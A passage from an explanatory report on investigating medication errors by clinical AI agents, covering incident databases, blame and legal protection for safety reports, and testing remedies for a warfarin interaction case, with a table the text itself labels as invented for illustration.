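The existing evidence covers only some of the five steps. Bao and colleagues traced four of Decision2Care's errors to single imaging reports, but the agent was not treating patients, so there was no later care to improve. The Bern intensive care unit's logs successfully revealed a fault, a misleading risk score. At the Penda clinics in Nairobi, clinicians ignored fewer warnings after managers tracked the problem and colleagues coached them. This example comes closest to covering all five steps, but the software was checking the clinicians' work, and the comparison between visits with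 and without the tool did not isolate the effect of the coaching.

Researchers often don't collect the data such a study would need. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviewed how 11 studies handled safety. Only two had planned structured monitoring of adverse events, mostly by asking patients about side effects. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

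### What incident databases capture about AI

Hospitals could also learn from one another's errors through shared databases, but reporting is incomplete even where rules require it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had reported five of the 15 recorded events in its sample that they should have reported to the federal Medicare agency or their state.

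Errors that involve AI are even harder to count. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025) describes a preliminary exploration of the AI-related reports in Pennsylvania's large state database of safety events. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), which runs the database, asks hospitals to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description of such an event and to name the software. This makes the reports easier to find, but only if the person writing the report knows that AI was involved. The agency warns that events may go unreported when a clinician follows a wrong recommendation and nobody notices until much later, as happened in the warfarin case.

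The FDA's public database of medical device reports, MAUDE, has similar limits. It covers deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that someone has linked to a device, so an AI agent that the FDA does not regulate as a device may never appear in it. Researchers also can't calculate how often a product fails from the number of reports, because many events go unreported and nobody knows how often each product is used.

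Automatic logs alone make poor incident reports. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* argues that they can be hard to interpret and may lack the clinical context that investigators need to reproduce an error. It recommends learning from the reports that doctors, patients and companies file about drug side effects. These give the drug's name, dose and batch number, the reason for the prescription, the patient's other medicines, the reaction and its treatment, and the staff's working conditions.

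A report on the warfarin case could follow the same pattern. It would list the versions of the model and its prompt instead of the batch number, and the trail would supply a record of the agent's search and proposal. A person would have to add information about the warfarin, the bleed and the physician's workload. With thousands of such reports, an agency could see whether AI agents from different suppliers were missing the same kind of prescription.

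### Learning and blame

Staff are more likely to report errors if they don't expect to be punished. Some countries therefore protect safety reports by law. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send their analyses of errors to approved safety organizations, and generally keeps those analyses confidential and out of court. It doesn't protect patients' records or other information that exists separately from the safety work. A hospital that keeps an AI agent's execution log as part of its normal operations would probably have to hand it over in a lawsuit, while the quality team's discussion of the log might stay protected.

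This division is reasonable. The family of the woman who bled needs the facts in the log, and a law that hid them would put the hospital's interests above hers. The investigators need the physician to say honestly that the ward was overwhelmed or that everyone there clicks through the agent's proposals, and the physician is less likely to admit this if the statement could be used in court.

But the raw log can still change how people behave. A physician who knows a lawyer may read it might leave each proposal open for two minutes to appear careful, choose "clinical judgment" from a menu instead of giving the real reason for an override, or settle a doubt by phone so that no message remains. The trail would become less accurate as people relied on it more. These effects are plausible, but measurement is needed to know whether they are common.

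Fear of blame is only one reason staff don't report errors. *AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses (SAFE-Nurse)* attributes underreporting by nurses to workload and limited feedback as well as a culture of blame. A consultant writing on Lean Blog interprets the inspectors' findings as evidence that staff stayed silent less from fear than because they had learned that reports rarely led to anything. Staff may not have wanted to tell a federal inspector that they were afraid, but this interpretation still suggests that legal protection won't be enough if hospitals never tell staff what happened to their reports. Peerally and colleagues also describe poor feedback as a weakness of root cause analysis that leaves staff disenchanted.

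Removing names doesn't prevent blame either. Reports of root cause analyses in Hong Kong's public hospitals do not identify staff, partly to reduce blame, yet 46% of the causes they listed were staff behavior. The most common cause was failure to follow a policy. Kwok and colleagues noticed that many reports called this a "violation" even when the person had only forgotten a step, and did not explain why it happened.

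A hospital could remove clinicians' names from the trails it gives its quality team and report acceptance times only for whole wards. It could also require investigators to look at other physicians' trails before they criticize one person. If most physicians at the hospital accept similar proposals within 30 seconds, a physician who accepted one in 22 seconds was following normal practice there, and retraining that physician will not change the practice.

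### Two remedies for the warfarin case

Suppose the conference on the warfarin case ends with two proposals. The first would change the agent's instructions so that its reasoning text always discusses medicines prescribed elsewhere. The second would add pharmacy records to the medication list and have ordinary software block trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole whenever the list contains warfarin.

The second proposal needs both parts. Thongprayoon and colleagues recommend fixed safety rules that a model can't override, such as one that forbids giving potassium to a patient whose blood potassium is already too high. They also warn that an agent may overlook a reason to avoid a drug if it hasn't retrieved the relevant history. A fixed rule has the same weakness, because it would not have blocked the woman's order while warfarin was missing from the list.

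The hospital could first test both remedies on 200 stored cases. In half of them the patient takes warfarin prescribed elsewhere, and in the rest the patient takes none. Pharmacists have determined who takes warfarin by interviewing the patients and calling their pharmacies. The results below are invented to show what the hospital should measure.

| Result | Original agent | New instructions for the text | Repaired list and fixed rule |
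|---|---|---|---|
| Text discusses outside prescriptions (of 200) | 6 | 194 | 8 |
| List shows the patient's warfarin (of 100) | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Antibiotic reaches the physician for approval despite the warfarin (of 100) | 92 | 88 | 9 |
| Antibiotic blocked although the patient takes no warfarin (of 100) | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The repaired list prevented 83 of the 92 dangerous proposals. The new instructions prevented only four, a difference that could be due to chance, yet a reviewer who graded only the reasoning text would choose them. The repaired list also blocked the antibiotic for seven patients who didn't take warfarin, perhaps because the pharmacy records included old prescriptions. The physician would need a way to correct the list for these patients.

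New instructions could still be a good remedy if they changed what the agent did. If the agent had to stop and ask the physician whether the patient took anything else, it might make far fewer dangerous proposals. That would be cheaper than connecting pharmacy records and could also catch drugs missing from them. The hospital would count orders to find out whether dangerous proposals had fallen, and could then use both remedies.

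Stored cases can't show how busy physicians will respond, so the next test has to be on the wards. The hospital could introduce the repaired list one ward at a time, in random order, and compare those wards with the ones still waiting. The cardiac arrest trial also has hospitals or wards start at different times. Staff would count how many patients received both drugs, using pharmacy records instead of the agent's own trail.

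Counting dangerous orders would reveal a failed remedy much sooner than waiting to see whether another patient bleeds. Suppose the hospital treats 2,000 urinary infections a year, one in 1,000 leads to this dangerous order, and one in ten of those orders causes a serious bleed. If the remedy did nothing, the hospital would still have an 82% chance of a year without such a bleed (0.9999^2000), but only a 14% chance of a year without a dangerous order (0.999^2000).

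Even if the repair works, the hospital still has to tell the outside clinic that its prescriptions were not reaching the hospital. It also has to tell the supplier that its agent labeled two entries from one hospital as the patient's "current medications", because other customers may have the same restricted search. Those hospitals could then check their own logs for antibiotic orders that followed such a search and call the patients who are still taking the pills.
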